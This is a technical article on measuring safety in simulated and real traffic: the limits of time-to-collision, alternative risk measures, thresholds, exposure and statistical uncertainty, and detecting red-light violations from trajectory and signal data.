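A car that brakes at a constant 3 m/s² and stops 2 m behind a stationary car reaches a minimum TTC of 1.15 s, when its speed has dropped to 12 km/h. The minimum is the same for any approach speed above that. Drivers who ease off the brake near the end keep TTC somewhat higher, but an evaluator with a 1.5 s threshold could still flag a large share of the cars that join a queue. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) observes that countless encounters with TTC below 1.5 s end safely, and stops like these are one reason to expect that.

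On a map, these false alarms cluster partway round turns, along bends, and a few metres behind stopped vehicles. On bends and in turns, they end without anyone braking or swerving. In queues, the following vehicle is already slowing hard enough to stop in time.

Projecting each vehicle along its lane removes most of the alarms on bends and in turns. This creates a serious problem for a learned model, whose vehicles may leave their lanes, because the projection bends every path back into the lane and hides the drift the evaluator should find. For queues, the acceleration-aware formula correctly gives no collision, but it is sensitive to noise. A car travelling at 15 m/s and braking at 3 m/s², 39.5 m from the queue, will stop 2 m short of it. If noise lowers the measured braking to 2.8 m/s², the formula predicts a collision in 4.7 s.

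### Predicting more than one path

Instead of looking for a better single prediction, a program can generate many. Mohamed and Saunier (2013), in *The Influence of Motion Prediction Methods on Surrogate Safety Measures*, compared four ways of doing so on video of 82 collisions and 213 conflicts that ended without one:

- **Constant velocity** projects a single point straight ahead.
- **Normal adaptation** draws 100 paths per vehicle with small random changes of speed and direction at each step, at rates of up to 2 m/s² and 0.2 radians per second.
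- **Initial positions** projects many tracked points on each vehicle at constant velocity, which roughly accounts for its size.
- **Motion patterns** matches each vehicle to typical paths learned from traffic at that site, and runs it along them at its current speed.

The constant-velocity method produced the fewest TTC values, often only a handful per encounter. Initial positions and motion patterns produced the most values, and usually the lowest ones. Mohamed and Saunier treat the larger number of values as a sign of robustness, because a longer series is less affected by noise. But a method can also produce many values by predicting collisions too readily.

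Their results for the two favoured methods suggest that this happened. With initial positions, the minimum TTC was under 0.5 s in 82% of the collisions, but also in 37% of the conflicts. With motion patterns the shares were 62% and 12%, which separates collisions from conflicts much better. But motion patterns also missed more encounters, giving no TTC for 7% of the collisions, compared with 2% for initial positions. Learned patterns also share the drawback of lane projection. If the evaluator learns them from the model under test, they will include the flaws in its driving, so they should come from real traffic.

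Mohamed and Saunier also estimated the chance that evasive action would fail. They sampled random combinations of braking, accelerating and steering for both road users, within the limits of a real car, and calculated the share that still ended in a collision. In 60% of the conflicts, this share never rose above 0.2. It exceeded 0.8 in 41% of the collisions but stayed below 0.2 in 17% of them, so those drivers apparently had many ways to avoid the crash and used none of them.

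Probabilistic methods attach an uncertainty to the prediction. *Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support* (Eggert and Puphal, 2023) compares three, all of which assume constant velocity. The simplest replaces the time to contact with the time to the closest encounter, −(r·w)/|w|², where r is the relative position and w the relative velocity, and lowers the risk the farther apart the vehicles will be at that time. It therefore gives a value for the near miss at the crossing, where TTC gives none. The second represents each vehicle's predicted position as a bell curve that widens with time and measures how much the two curves overlap.

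The third, survival analysis, assumes that at any moment something may happen to make the prediction obsolete, such as a driver braking. Let r₀ be the rate of such escapes and r_c the rate of collisions, which rises steeply as the predicted distance shrinks. The probability that neither has happened after s seconds is

S(s) = exp(−∫₀ˢ (r₀ + r_c(u)) du),

and the risk is 1 − r₀∫₀^∞ S(s) ds, the probability that a collision comes before an escape. With an escape rate of 0.5 per second, a prediction has a 61% chance of still holding after 1 s and less than 1% after 10 s. Distant collisions therefore count for little, and the evaluator needs no hard cut-off.

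Eggert and Puphal tested the measures on 14 reconstructed German crashes, seven between vehicles on parallel paths and seven at junctions. They altered each crash to make a near-crash version and a harmless one.

| Measure | Crash detected before impact, parallel / junction | Alarms in 14 near-crashes | Alarms in 14 harmless versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| TTC | 0.76 s / not applicable | not tested | not tested |
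| Closest encounter | 0.47 s / 0.45 s | 11 | 2 |
| Overlapping bell curves | 1.36 s / 0.85 s | 13 | 2 |
| Survival analysis | 1.46 s / 1.14 s | 3 | 0 |

Survival analysis did best, but the test is small, and Eggert and Puphal chose the parameters themselves. Also, an alarm in a near-crash is a mistake for a system that brakes automatically, but an evaluator counting near misses would want it. All three probabilistic measures detected crashes later at junctions, where speed changes made the constant-velocity assumption less accurate.

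### One second at 5 km/h and at 100 km/h

A car approaching a wall at 5 km/h from 1.4 m away has a TTC of 1 s, and so does a car 28 m from the wall at 100 km/h. The first driver risks a dented bumper, but the second will crash unless there is room to swerve.

Required deceleration separates these cases. It is the constant braking with which the follower would just avoid contact if the leader held its speed:

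required deceleration = c² / (2 × gap) = c / (2 × TTC),

with c again the closing speed. It is 0.7 m/s² at 5 km/h and 13.9 m/s² at 100 km/h. Mohamed and Saunier use 9.1 m/s² as the braking limit of a real car, so the faster driver cannot stop in time even with an instant reaction. Required deceleration also deals with the queue. The car that stops 2 m short from 15 m/s never needs more than 2.9 m/s², and by the time its TTC reaches the minimum of 1.15 s it needs only 1.5 m/s².

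*PRISMA* argues that required deceleration doesn't measure risk unless it is compared with the braking available. Braking at 3 m/s² is easy on dry asphalt but may be impossible on ice. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues make the same point about TTC thresholds. The formula also allows no time to react. If a driver needs t_r seconds to respond, the gap in the formula should be shortened by c × t_r, which leaves no gap when the TTC and the response time are both 1 s. Like TTC, required deceleration also fails for close following, because it is zero for two cars 5 m apart that are both travelling at 30 m/s.

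Expected impact speed indicates how bad the crash would be. If the driver brakes at a rate b over the whole gap, the closing speed at contact is √(c² − 2b × gap), or zero if the number under the root is negative. The car at 100 km/h still hits the wall at 59 km/h if it brakes at 9.1 m/s² immediately. If the driver takes 1 s to respond, it hits at 100 km/h. Because the result depends on the assumed response, an evaluator should state that assumption and apply it to both real and simulated traffic.

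*Mitigating Metropolitan Carbon Emissions with Dynamic Eco-driving at Scale* (2024) assessed simulated traffic at 100 intersections with simpler measures used alongside TTC and PET, including the highest speed of either vehicle during the conflict and the difference between their speeds. These simpler measures need no assumption about braking, but they describe the encounter, not the impact. None of these measures includes mass, which affects how much each vehicle's velocity changes in a collision. If a 15-tonne lorry and a 1.5-tonne car collide at a closing speed of 10 m/s and stay together, the car's velocity changes by 9.1 m/s and the lorry's by 0.9 m/s.

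### Noise in the measured speeds

At a gap of 10 m and a closing speed of 2 m/s, TTC is 5 s. An error of up to 1 m/s in the closing speed can put TTC anywhere from 3.3 s to 10 s. For small errors, TTC changes by roughly TTC²/gap for each metre per second of error. For a given TTC, noise therefore has the largest effect when the vehicles are close together and closing slowly, as most pairs in dense traffic are.

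When the closing speed is near zero, a measurement error can change its sign. Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues note that TTC then jumps between having a finite value and having none. Unsmoothed positions can produce an error of about 2 m/s in closing speed. If two cars hold a steady 10 m gap, a false closing speed above 2.5 m/s brings TTC below 4 s, and with normally distributed errors this happens in about one frame in ten. Over a minute of driving, the pair would almost certainly register a TTC event although the cars never approached each other. These false events usually appear as single-frame dips surrounded by frames with no finite TTC.

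A microsimulator outputs exact speeds, but speeds taken from video are noisy, and this noise alone can make real traffic look more dangerous than simulated traffic. If a learned model outputs positions that jitter from step to step, speeds computed from them will produce false events and may make the simulated traffic look more dangerous instead. The evaluator should apply the same smoothing to the real and simulated data and check that the results hold when the amount of smoothing changes. Too much smoothing flattens real emergency braking as well as noise.

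Another common safeguard is a minimum closing speed. *hia-gat* (2026), which predicts conflicts on freeways, ignores pairs closing at less than 0.5 feet per second (0.15 m/s). That removes pairs moving at almost the same speed, but it is far too low to protect against speed errors of 1 or 2 m/s. A cut-off of 1 m/s would protect better, but it would also drop a car that rolls into the one ahead at walking pace.

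For averages and plots, it helps to use inverse TTC, the closing speed divided by the gap. In the example above, an error of 1 m/s shifts inverse TTC from 0.2 per second by up to 0.1 in either direction, and it passes through zero without a jump. *Method for Comparison of Surrogate Safety Measures in Multi-Vehicle Scenarios* (2023) adds that TTC is often undefined for the car ahead or the car behind during a lane change, so the two cannot be compared, whereas inverse TTC can be set to zero for a pair not on a collision course.

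### Newer measures for conflicts from the side

A program that computes TTC only within lanes detects a cut-in late. In a simulation by Mullakkal-Babu and colleagues, a car 10.5 m ahead in the next lane began to move across at 2 s. TTC gave no warning until about 4.6 s, when the car crossed the lane line and the estimated risk jumped. Two-dimensional TTC fixes this delay, but it still does not distinguish a predicted graze from a predicted direct hit.

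The modified emergency index of Cheng and colleagues distinguishes them. It divides the depth to which the two outlines would overlap, measured at right angles to their relative motion, by the two-dimensional TTC. The result, in metres per second, is roughly how fast the vehicles must move out of each other's way. If two 5 m cars are each 30 m from a crossing that they would reach together at 10 m/s, the depth is 4.95 m and the TTC is 2.65 s, so the index is 1.9 m/s. Among the recorded conflicts, the threshold for the most dangerous 5% was 1.52 m/s, and for the most dangerous 1% it was 2.13 m/s.

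In one of those conflicts, the automated car turned right as a pedestrian prepared to pass behind it. Two-dimensional TTC was 0.60 s, but the predicted overlap was only 1.4 mm, so the index was close to zero. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the danger was small. They may be right, but no camera measures position to a millimetre, and an error of 10 cm could turn a graze into a substantial impact. The index allows for a safety margin around each vehicle, but they set that margin to zero. Their evidence consists of four such cases, and they acknowledge that they have not yet compared the index with accidents.

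*Driving risk emerges from the required two-dimensional joint evasive acceleration* (2026) extends required deceleration to every direction with evasive acceleration, the smallest constant relative acceleration that would keep two vehicles apart. For the car 1 s from an obstacle at 100 km/h, braking would take 13.9 m/s², but a sideways shift of 2 m takes only about 4 m/s². At 5 km/h, also 1 s away, braking takes less than swerving, at 0.7 m/s². Cheng and Zheng report on the project's web page, *EA Paradigm*, that evasive acceleration gave warnings 120–267% earlier than TTC-based methods when each method's alarm threshold was set at its 99.5th percentile. The tests used five open datasets and more than 600 real crashes. The measure covers only one pair of vehicles at a time, so the manoeuvre that needs the least acceleration may lead into a third vehicle or off the road.

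*Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment* (2026) tests several rival measures developed elsewhere and introduces a new one. It uses recordings from the 100-Car study and the much larger SHRP2, two American studies that fitted instruments to ordinary people's cars. One rival, two-dimensional TTC, comes from *Modeling driver's evasive behavior during safety-critical lane changes* (2022), and its formula assumes that both vehicles have the same heading. Another, the generalised measure from Jiao, Calvert and colleagues' *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale* (2026), scores how unusually small a spacing is for the circumstances. The new measure is a neural network trained on pairs of moments, one more dangerous than the other.

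| Measure | Mean warning time, 100-Car | Mean warning time, SHRP2 crashes | Share of alarms correct when catching 80% of SHRP2 crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | 3.29 s | 1.83 s | 0% |
| Time advantage | 2.94 s | 0.75 s | 87% |
| Emergency index (original) | 3.45 s | 2.09 s | 93% |
| Generalised measure | 3.49 s | 2.63 s | 96% |
| New learned score | 4.32 s | 5.96 s | 96% |

The warning times are the longest each measure achieved with at least 90% of its alarms correct. The older measures perform similarly on the 100-Car recordings, but those based on simple motion do much worse than the others on SHRP2. The 0% for two-dimensional TTC probably means that no threshold caught 80% of the crashes, which would happen if the formula gave no finite value in more than a fifth of them. The assumption of equal headings could explain the missing values, so the result does not show that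 TTC computed from properly oriented rectangles would also fail.

The learned score gives six seconds of warning, but many conflicts have barely begun that long before impact. The score could warn that early by detecting the general conditions in which crashes happen, such as high speed in dense traffic, which would be useful in a car but less so for judging a particular encounter. When the same network was trained only on simulated conflicts, it did little better than chance on real ones. A score fitted to real crashes may be just as unreliable when applied to simulated vehicles.

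## Turning time-to-collision values into comparable counts

A program that calculates TTC for 780 pairs of vehicles ten times a second does about 28 million calculations in an hour. To compare two models, an evaluator must reduce the results to a few numbers, and how they do this can change which model looks safer.

### Choosing a threshold

Researchers count TTC events at thresholds from 1 s to 4 s. Westhofen lists published values of 1, 1.22, 1.5 and 3 s. Simulation studies most often use 1.5 s, the default in the Federal Highway Administration's SSAM. This program finds conflicts in the trajectories from several microsimulators. St-Aubin (2016), in *Driver Behaviour and Road Safety Analysis Using Computer Vision*, links 1.5 s to the average human reaction time. A driver with that reaction time who first notices the danger at a TTC of 1.5 s has no time left to brake. Most drivers notice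 earlier, so the threshold is a convention and does not separate safe from unsafe driving.

The choice of threshold strongly affects how many events a queue produces. When a car brakes steadily and stops 2 m behind a stationary one, a 1 s threshold counts the stop only if the car brakes harder than 4 m/s², which is firm braking. A 1.5 s threshold counts it above 1.8 m/s², and a 4 s threshold above 0.25 m/s², so at 4 s almost every car that joins a queue produces an event. With a 4 s threshold, the count at a signalised junction therefore depends heavily on how many vehicles had to stop.

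A low threshold leaves out most ordinary driving, but it also leaves few events to compare. The Federal Highway Administration simulated a diamond interchange and a double roundabout in light traffic, ten times each, and counted conflicts between vehicles changing lanes:

| TTC threshold | Diamond interchange, mean per run | Double roundabout, mean per run | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 1.1 | 2.0 | +82% |
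| 1.0 s | 4.9 | 6.4 | +31% |
| 1.5 s | 9.9 | 15.0 | +52% |

Only the difference at 1.5 s was statistically significant. The largest percentage difference rests on one or two events per run.

Another approach is to derive the threshold from the data. *Analyzing Roundabout Safety under Mixed Traffic* (Maji and Ghosh, 2025) does this with extreme value theory, the statistics of rare, extreme observations. According to the theory, values far enough into the tail of a distribution follow a known family of curves, so the analyst sets the threshold where that family begins to fit. This suits a study of one site, but in a comparison of models, each model could end up with its own threshold. The evaluator should therefore derive the threshold from the reference traffic and apply it to every model. A simpler option is to report counts at 1, 1.5, 2, 3 and 4 s.

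### From time steps to events

The number of time steps with a low TTC depends on the recording's frame rate. The same two-second encounter produces 20 low values at ten frames a second and 60 at thirty. St-Aubin gives this as one reason not to pool all the values from a site. Slow vehicles and large observation areas also produce more values, because each pair of road users stays in view for longer.

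The program therefore has to merge successive steps of one pair into one event. It can open an event when TTC falls below the threshold and close it only after TTC has stayed above the threshold for some minimum time, such as 1 s. Suppose TTC, measured every tenth of a second, runs 1.6, 1.4, 1.6, 1.4, 1.3, 1.2, 1.6, 1.4, 1.7 s, and the threshold is 1.5 s. Without the minimum time, the five low steps would count as three events in less than a second.

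Programs differ in when they end an encounter. When a pair of vehicles is no longer about to collide, SSAM keeps it on its list of conflicting pairs until the post-encroachment time can fall no further or a time limit has passed. It then saves one conflict with the pair's lowest TTC. SUMO keeps an encounter open for as long as one vehicle follows the other, and by default for another 5 s after they part. If a driver closes in on the same leader three times during a minute of stop-and-go traffic, SUMO logs one encounter, but a program with a 1 s rule for ending events could count three.

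A follower-leader pair with several separate close approaches should count more than once if the question is how often followers get too close, but only once if the question is how widespread the behaviour is. If a model has 90 events from 30 pairs and real traffic has 90 events from 85 pairs, a few of the model's vehicles are repeatedly closing in on their leaders and dropping back. Either count is valid only after the program has removed duplicate records of the same encounter.

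The evaluator also has to decide which conflicts to discard. In its tests of SSAM, the Federal Highway Administration removed simulated crashes (TTC of zero), which it attributed to approximations in the simulators, and conflicts below 16 km/h. In one scenario, an average run had 74.5 conflicts, and removing 33 crashes and 16 slow conflicts left 25.5. With a learned model, the evaluator should count crashes separately. Discarding them would be a serious mistake, because driving into other vehicles may be the model's worst fault.

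### Summarising one encounter

The lowest TTC is the usual summary of an encounter, but three others are in use. Take a car that closes on its leader, brakes and falls back. Its TTC at half-second intervals is

3.9, 3.4, 2.9, 2.4, 1.9, 1.4, 1.1, 1.0, 1.2, 1.8, 3.0 s,

after which the cars separate and TTC is infinite.

**The minimum** is 1.0 s.

**The 15th percentile** is the value that 15% of the encounter's finite TTC values fall below. With 11 values, it is halfway between the second and third lowest (1.1 and 1.2 s), or 1.15 s.

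**Time-exposed TTC** (TET) is the time spent at or below a threshold τ. With Δt for the time step,

TET = Σ Δt, over the steps where TTC ≤ τ.

At a threshold of 1.5 s, four values count, so TET is 4 × 0.5 = 2.0 s.

**Time-integrated TTC** (TIT) also includes how far TTC fell below the threshold:

TIT = Σ (τ − TTC) Δt, over the same steps.

The four shortfalls are 0.1, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 s, so TIT is 1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 s². The unit is seconds squared because the formula multiplies one time by another.

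Minderhoud and Bovy (2001) introduced TET and TIT in *Extended time-to-collision measures for road traffic safety assessment* to compare traffic with and without changes such as driver support systems. TET is the same for two seconds at a TTC of 1.4 s as for two seconds at 0.3 s. TIT differs between those cases, at 0.2 and 2.4 s², but a long, mild approach can have the same TIT as a short, dangerous one. For example, three seconds at a TTC of 1.3 s and half a second at 0.3 s both give 0.6 s².

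Flaws in the data also affect the four summaries differently. The table shows each summary recalculated with the lowest value misread as 0.2 s, and separately with a recording that starts 10 s earlier, when the car is already approaching at the same closing speed.

| Summary | Original series | 1.0 s misread as 0.2 s | Recording starts 10 s earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 1.0 s | 0.2 s | 1.0 s |
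| 15th percentile | 1.15 s | 1.15 s | 1.85 s |
| TET (1.5 s threshold) | 2.0 s | 2.0 s | 2.0 s |
| TIT (1.5 s threshold) | 0.65 s² | 1.05 s² | 0.65 s² |

A single bad frame can change the minimum TTC, so *Comparison of Various Time-to-Collision Prediction and Aggregation Methods for Surrogate Safety Analysis* (St-Aubin, Saunier and Miranda-Moreno, 2015) recommends using the 15th percentile instead. But the percentile depends on the length of the recording. In the last column, the same encounter no longer counts as an event at the 1.5 s threshold, only because the recording includes more of the harmless part. An evaluator who uses the percentile should fix the range of values included, for instance by dropping every TTC above 5 s.

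Choosing between the minimum and a percentile may matter less in practice than this example suggests. St-Aubin's thesis covers 196,808 road users in 35 merging zones at Québec roundabouts. He ranked the zones by the hourly number of pairs with a TTC below 1.5 s, using first the minimum and then the 15th percentile, and the two rankings were almost identical (rank correlation 0.99). Switching from constant-velocity prediction to learned motion patterns changed the ranking far more (0.71). The choice between minimum and percentile mattered more when he ranked zones by their average TTC, with a correlation of 0.85 under motion patterns. Counts can differ even when the rankings agree, so an evaluator can't compare a count based on minimums with a published one based on percentiles.

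St-Aubin objects to the minimum time-to-collision mainly because video tracking is noisy. A rule-based microsimulator has no such noise, so the minimum is the better choice there. It keeps brief, real dips that the percentile would remove. If either dataset in a comparison is noisy, both need the same smoothing and the same summary statistic.

### Exposure

Twice as much traffic produces more than twice as many encounters. At 20 merging zones in Québec and Sweden, St-Aubin counted the pairs of road users present at the same time and fitted the formula

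pairs per hour = 0.0014Q² + 0.0311Q − 4.54,

where Q is the number of vehicles per hour. At 500 vehicles an hour this gives 361 pairs, and at 1,000 it gives 1,427. The growth is quadratic because each arriving vehicle forms a new pair with every vehicle already there. Time in the scene has a similar effect. If vehicles take longer to cross the junction, more of them are present at once.

An evaluator therefore divides the count by exposure, the number of opportunities for an event. A common measure is vehicle-seconds, the sum of the time each vehicle spent in the scene. Suppose two models each simulate 1,000 vehicles. In model A, each vehicle stays for 30 s and 60 TTC events occur. In model B, each stays for 45 s and 90 events occur. A has 30,000 vehicle-seconds and B has 45,000, so both have 2 events per 1,000 vehicle-seconds. Comparing only the counts would make B look 50% more dangerous.

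The equal rates are a fair comparison if model B's vehicles take longer because it simulates a longer stretch of road. If they take longer because they drive more slowly than real ones would, each trip through the junction involves more events than it should, and the rate does not reflect this. Time spent standing still distorts the rate even more. If the vehicles in model A each waited an extra 20 s at the light without any new event, exposure would rise to 50,000 vehicle-seconds and the rate would fall from 2 to 1.2 without any improvement in driving.

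Dividing by the number of following pairs avoids much of this problem. The program counts each pair in which one vehicle travelled behind another within a stated distance, such as 50 m, and reports the share of pairs that had an event. Vehicles alone on the road and extra time spent waiting behind the same leader then add nothing to exposure. This works only for events between vehicles in the same lane. Crossing conflicts need their own denominator, such as the number of pairs that pass through the same crossing area within 5 s of each other.

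No denominator removes the effect of density entirely. In the Federal Highway Administration's simulations of one four-way signalised intersection, conflicts per 100 entering vehicles rose from 1.8 in light traffic to 3.7 in medium and 26.2 in heavy traffic. St-Aubin found that busier zones had more serious events in total, but the share of pairs with a serious event fell, or at least did not rise as fast. These findings are compatible because each vehicle meets more others as traffic grows. The safest course is to run the model with the same arrivals per hour as the reference traffic, and to use rates only to correct for the remaining differences.

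### How uncertain a count is

If TTC events occurred independently, their count would follow the same square-root rule as crash counts, and a count of 60 would have a 95% interval of roughly 45 to 75. The interval is lopsided for small counts, running from 1.1 to 10.2 for a count of 4. A count of zero is compatible with a true average of up to 3, so a model with no TTC events in 10,000 vehicle-seconds could still have a rate of 0.3 per 1,000 vehicle-seconds.

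TTC events are not independent, however. When the first car in a moving queue brakes hard, each driver behind it may have to do the same, so one hard stop can produce several events. Suppose the 60 events came from 12 hard stops that produced five events each. The number of stops is then the random quantity, so the standard deviation of the event count is 5 × √12 ≈ 17 instead of 8, and the interval widens to about 26 to 94. If a second model has 100 events in the same exposure, the difference between the models is 3.2 standard deviations if events are independent, but only 1.4 if they occur in clusters of five.

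Repeated runs deal with clustering without any need to model it. The evaluator runs the simulation with several random seeds, the numbers that determine when vehicles arrive and how individual drivers behave, and treats each run as one observation. With n runs and a standard deviation s between them, the 95% interval for the mean is

mean ± t × s/√n,

where t is 2.26 for ten runs. In heavy traffic, the Federal Highway Administration's diamond interchange averaged 43.9 lane-change conflicts per run with a variance of 76.1. Independent events would have a variance equal to the mean. The interval from the runs is 38 to 50, about half as wide again as independence would give. The double roundabout's variance also exceeded its mean, at 498 against 349. Ten runs measure a variance only roughly, but the direction is what clustering would produce.

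The t statistic for comparing two designs or models with n runs each is the difference between their means divided by √((s₁² + s₂²)/n). For the two interchanges in light traffic at the 1.5 s threshold, it is 5.1 / √((3.88 + 16.0)/10) = 3.6, well above the 2.1 needed for significance. At the 1.0 s threshold it is 1.9, just below that cutoff.

Rerunning one trained network with new seeds measures only the variation between simulations. Retraining the network from a different starting point may change how it drives, so a claim about a training method needs several trained networks. Street recordings cannot be rerun, but the evaluator can divide a recording into signal cycles and resample whole cycles at random. This keeps the events of one queue together as long as the queue clears at each green. If queues last longer than one cycle, the evaluator must resample longer blocks.

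### What to compare the count with

A traffic simulator's TTC count needs a reference value from real traffic. Another simulator may be a poor substitute, even when it supplied the training data and is therefore the natural reference. The Federal Highway Administration built the same intersection in four microsimulators and ran the morning peak. SSAM counted 85 conflicts in VISSIM, 271 in AIMSUN, 427 in Paramics and 2,178 in TEXAS. Each total comes from a single run, but run-to-run variation is far too small to explain a 25-fold range. Networks trained on TEXAS and VISSIM could each match their source perfectly and still differ 25-fold in their conflict counts.

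Matching the reference at one threshold is also weak evidence of realism. In this invented example, the model agrees with the street exactly at 4 s:

| TTC events per 1,000 vehicle-seconds | Street | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 s | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Below 2 s | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Below 3 s | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Below 4 s | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The model's vehicles come within a second of colliding eight times as often as real vehicles do, but an evaluator who used only the number of encounters with a minimum TTC below 4 s would call the model realistic. Comparing the whole distribution of minimum TTCs shows the difference. It's best to plot rates, as here, because percentages would look the same for a model with twice as many encounters at every TTC.

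St-Aubin uses such curves to compare the safety of sites. If one site has a smaller share of encounters below every TTC value, it is probably safer. If the curves cross, the sites can't be ranked without knowing how much each TTC contributes to crash risk. He notes that some researchers consider moderately low TTCs beneficial because they keep drivers alert. Someone testing a simulator for realism doesn't need to know how TTC relates to crash risk, because any clear gap between the simulated and real curves is an error in the model, whichever curve is higher.

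The TTC distribution measured from street recordings can be wrong at the low end. With constant-velocity prediction, many of St-Aubin's 176,749 pairs had TTC values close to zero, yet the recordings contained only one collision. He regards those values as suspicious. A likely cause is that the method projects vehicles in a straight line, while vehicles in a roundabout follow a curve. A simulator tuned to match those values would produce more dangerous driving than the recordings show.

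## Counting red-light violations

A red-light violation involves one vehicle, a stop line and a signal, so the geometry is simpler than for TTC. Trajectories don't show which signal governed the vehicle or what colour the signal was, so a program also needs the position of each stop line, a list of which signal controls which movement, and a log of every signal's state over time.

### The procedure

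For each vehicle, the program takes these steps:

1. Find the stop line at the end of the vehicle's approach.
2. Work out the vehicle's movement (left, straight on or right) from the lane in which it leaves the junction, and look up the signal for that movement.
3. Measure the distance s from the stop line to the front bumper, negative before the line and positive after it, and find the two time steps between which s changes sign.
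4. Interpolate between them to get the crossing time.
5. Read the signal's state at that time.

If s₁ and s₂ are the distances at the two steps, t₁ is the time of the first and Δt is the time between them, then

crossing time = t₁ + Δt × (−s₁) / (s₂ − s₁).

If a car's bumper is 0.6 m before the line at 12.0 s and 0.9 m past it at 12.1 s, the car crosses at 12.04 s. If the signal turned red at 12.05 s, the crossing was legal, but a program that reads the signal at the later step reports a violation. With SUMO's default step of 1 s, this method can get the crossing time wrong by almost a second.

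Some maps don't mark stop lines. *Improving Traffic Signal Data Quality for the Waymo Open Motion Dataset* (Yan, Liang et al., 2025) instead used the points where the lanes inside the junction begin. The painted line may be several metres before those points, on the near side of a pedestrian crossing. At 10 m/s, a 5 m error delays the measured crossing by 0.5 s, enough to turn a legal crossing late in the yellow into a recorded violation.

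For a learned model, the stop line should run across the full width of the approach. Otherwise, a vehicle that has drifted out of its lane can enter the junction without crossing a stop line. If a vehicle never leaves the junction, its approach lane usually shows which signal applied.

### Hard cases

Most traffic rules concern the front of the vehicle, so the crossing time should be measured there too. Using the centre of a 5 m car instead delays the recorded crossing by 0.25 s at 10 m/s and by 2.5 s at 1 m/s. This delay creates false violations when the light has just turned red and hides real ones when a driver sets off just before green.

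A car that crosses the stop line before the signal turns red has not run the light. The usual example is a driver who enters on green, waits in the junction for a gap in oncoming traffic, and completes a left turn after the light turns red. A program that checks for vehicles inside the junction during red, rather than vehicles crossing the line during red, will wrongly count all of these drivers as violators.

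A car that stops with its bumper half a metre over the stop line has crossed it on red but has not entered the junction. The program should log these overruns separately because they pose little danger to cross traffic. It should also count at most one violation per vehicle per red phase, since jitter can move a stationary car back and forth across the line.

Where the law allows a turn on red after stopping, a turning vehicle commits a violation only if it didn't stop. The program can check whether its speed fell below a small threshold, such as 0.5 m/s, in the last few metres before the line. A flashing red usually works like a stop sign, so a program that treats it as an ordinary red will record a violation for nearly every vehicle that passes. A flashing yellow lets drivers proceed with caution. The Waymo dataset has a separate code for each flashing signal.

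Two movements that share a lane can have different signals. If the left arrow is red and the main signal is green, a car in that lane can legally go straight but not turn left.

A police officer's directions override the signal. A program that reads only the signal will therefore wrongly count a violation when an officer waves a car through on red, and miss a violation when a car drives off on green against an officer's raised hand. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports that Waymo recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, partly because they failed to stay stopped for police hand signals.

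### Yellow lights and stopping distance

Jurisdictions differ on whether a driver who could stop may enter on yellow. Here, only a crossing on red counts as a violation. Some of these crossings are hard to avoid because the driver is too close to stop when the light turns yellow but too far away to reach the line before it turns red.

A driver who takes t_r seconds to react and then brakes at a rate a from speed v needs a distance of

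stopping distance = v t_r + v² / (2a).

Engineers commonly assume a reaction time of 1 s and comfortable braking of about 3 m/s². At 15 m/s (54 km/h), a car travels 15 m while the driver reacts and 37.5 m while braking, or 52.5 m in total. During a 3 s yellow, a car that holds its speed travels 45 m. A driver between 45 and 52.5 m from the line when the yellow appears can therefore neither stop comfortably before the line nor reach it before the light turns red.

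For a yellow of length Y, the latest such crossing comes

t_r + v/(2a) − Y

seconds after the signal turns red, which is 0.5 s in this example. A yellow of 3.5 s would remove the problem at that speed. Simulators can create it by using one yellow for all roads. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles*, fix theirs at 3.0 s.

Whether the driver could have stopped depends on the braking available. At 15 m/s, a driver 45 m from the line needs to brake at 3.75 m/s², which is firm but easy on dry asphalt. On a slippery road that allows only 2 m/s², a driver at the same speed couldn't stop in time if the car was less than 71 m from the line when the yellow appeared, so some crossings up to 1.75 s into red would be unavoidable.

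An evaluator can run this check on every violation by computing the deceleration the car needed to stop at the line, v² / (2(d − v t_r)), where v is the car's speed and d its distance from the line when the yellow appeared, and t_r is the reaction time. A car 50 m away at 15 m/s needed 3.2 m/s² and crosses 0.3 s into red if it keeps going. A car 120 m away at the same speed crosses 5 s into red, but it needed only 1.1 m/s² and could easily have stopped.

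When a light turns yellow, human drivers don't all switch from going to stopping at the same distance from the junction. The Federal Highway Administration's *The Effects of In-Vehicle and Infrastructure-Based Collision Warnings at Signalized Intersections* (2009) reports a driving-simulator experiment in which the yellow appeared so close to the junction that researchers expected almost nobody to stop, but about a third of the drivers did. It also describes a follow-up that measured each driver's switching point separately. A realistic traffic model should reproduce this variety. One way to test this is to group vehicles by their time from the stop line when the yellow appears, and compare the share that stop in each group with the share in real traffic.

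### Violations created by bad signal data

Far more vehicles cross on green than on red, so even a small error in the signal data can produce more false violations than real ones. If 1,000 vehicles cross legally and the data wrongly show red for 1% of them, the program reports 10 false violations. If another 500 vehicles faced a red and 3 in 1,000 of them ran it, there would be one or two real violations.

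The errors in published data are much larger than 1%. The Waymo Open Motion Dataset contains more than 530,000 nine-second scenes recorded by Waymo's cars, of which over 360,000 include a signalised junction. Yan and colleagues found that 71.7% of the signal states in those scenes were missing or unknown, mainly because a car's cameras can't see the lights facing other traffic. Some of the recorded states were also wrong. According to the original data, at least one vehicle ran a red light in 15.7% of scenes.

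False violations often come in groups. Yan and colleagues describe a scene in which several waiting vehicles set off and crossed the stop line together while the left-turn signal was labeled red. A whole queue rarely runs a light, so the label was almost certainly wrong.

Their correction infers the signals from how vehicles move:

1. For each movement except right turns, average the speed and acceleration of nearby vehicles over the second before and the second after each moment, with more weight on vehicles close to the line.
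2. Treat fast or accelerating traffic as evidence of green, and stationary or hard-braking traffic as evidence of red.
3. Fill in missing states from this evidence, and overwrite a recorded state if the evidence against it is strong enough.
4. Choose the closest combination of green lights that a standard American signal controller permits. At a four-way junction there are ten.
5. Remove any red or green that lasts 3 s or less between two periods of the other colour, and turn the last 2 s of each green into yellow.

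Correcting the signals reduced the share of scenes with a violation from 15.7% to 2.9%, even though the 2.9% also covers the movements that originally had no signal state. Most of the original violations were therefore probably false.

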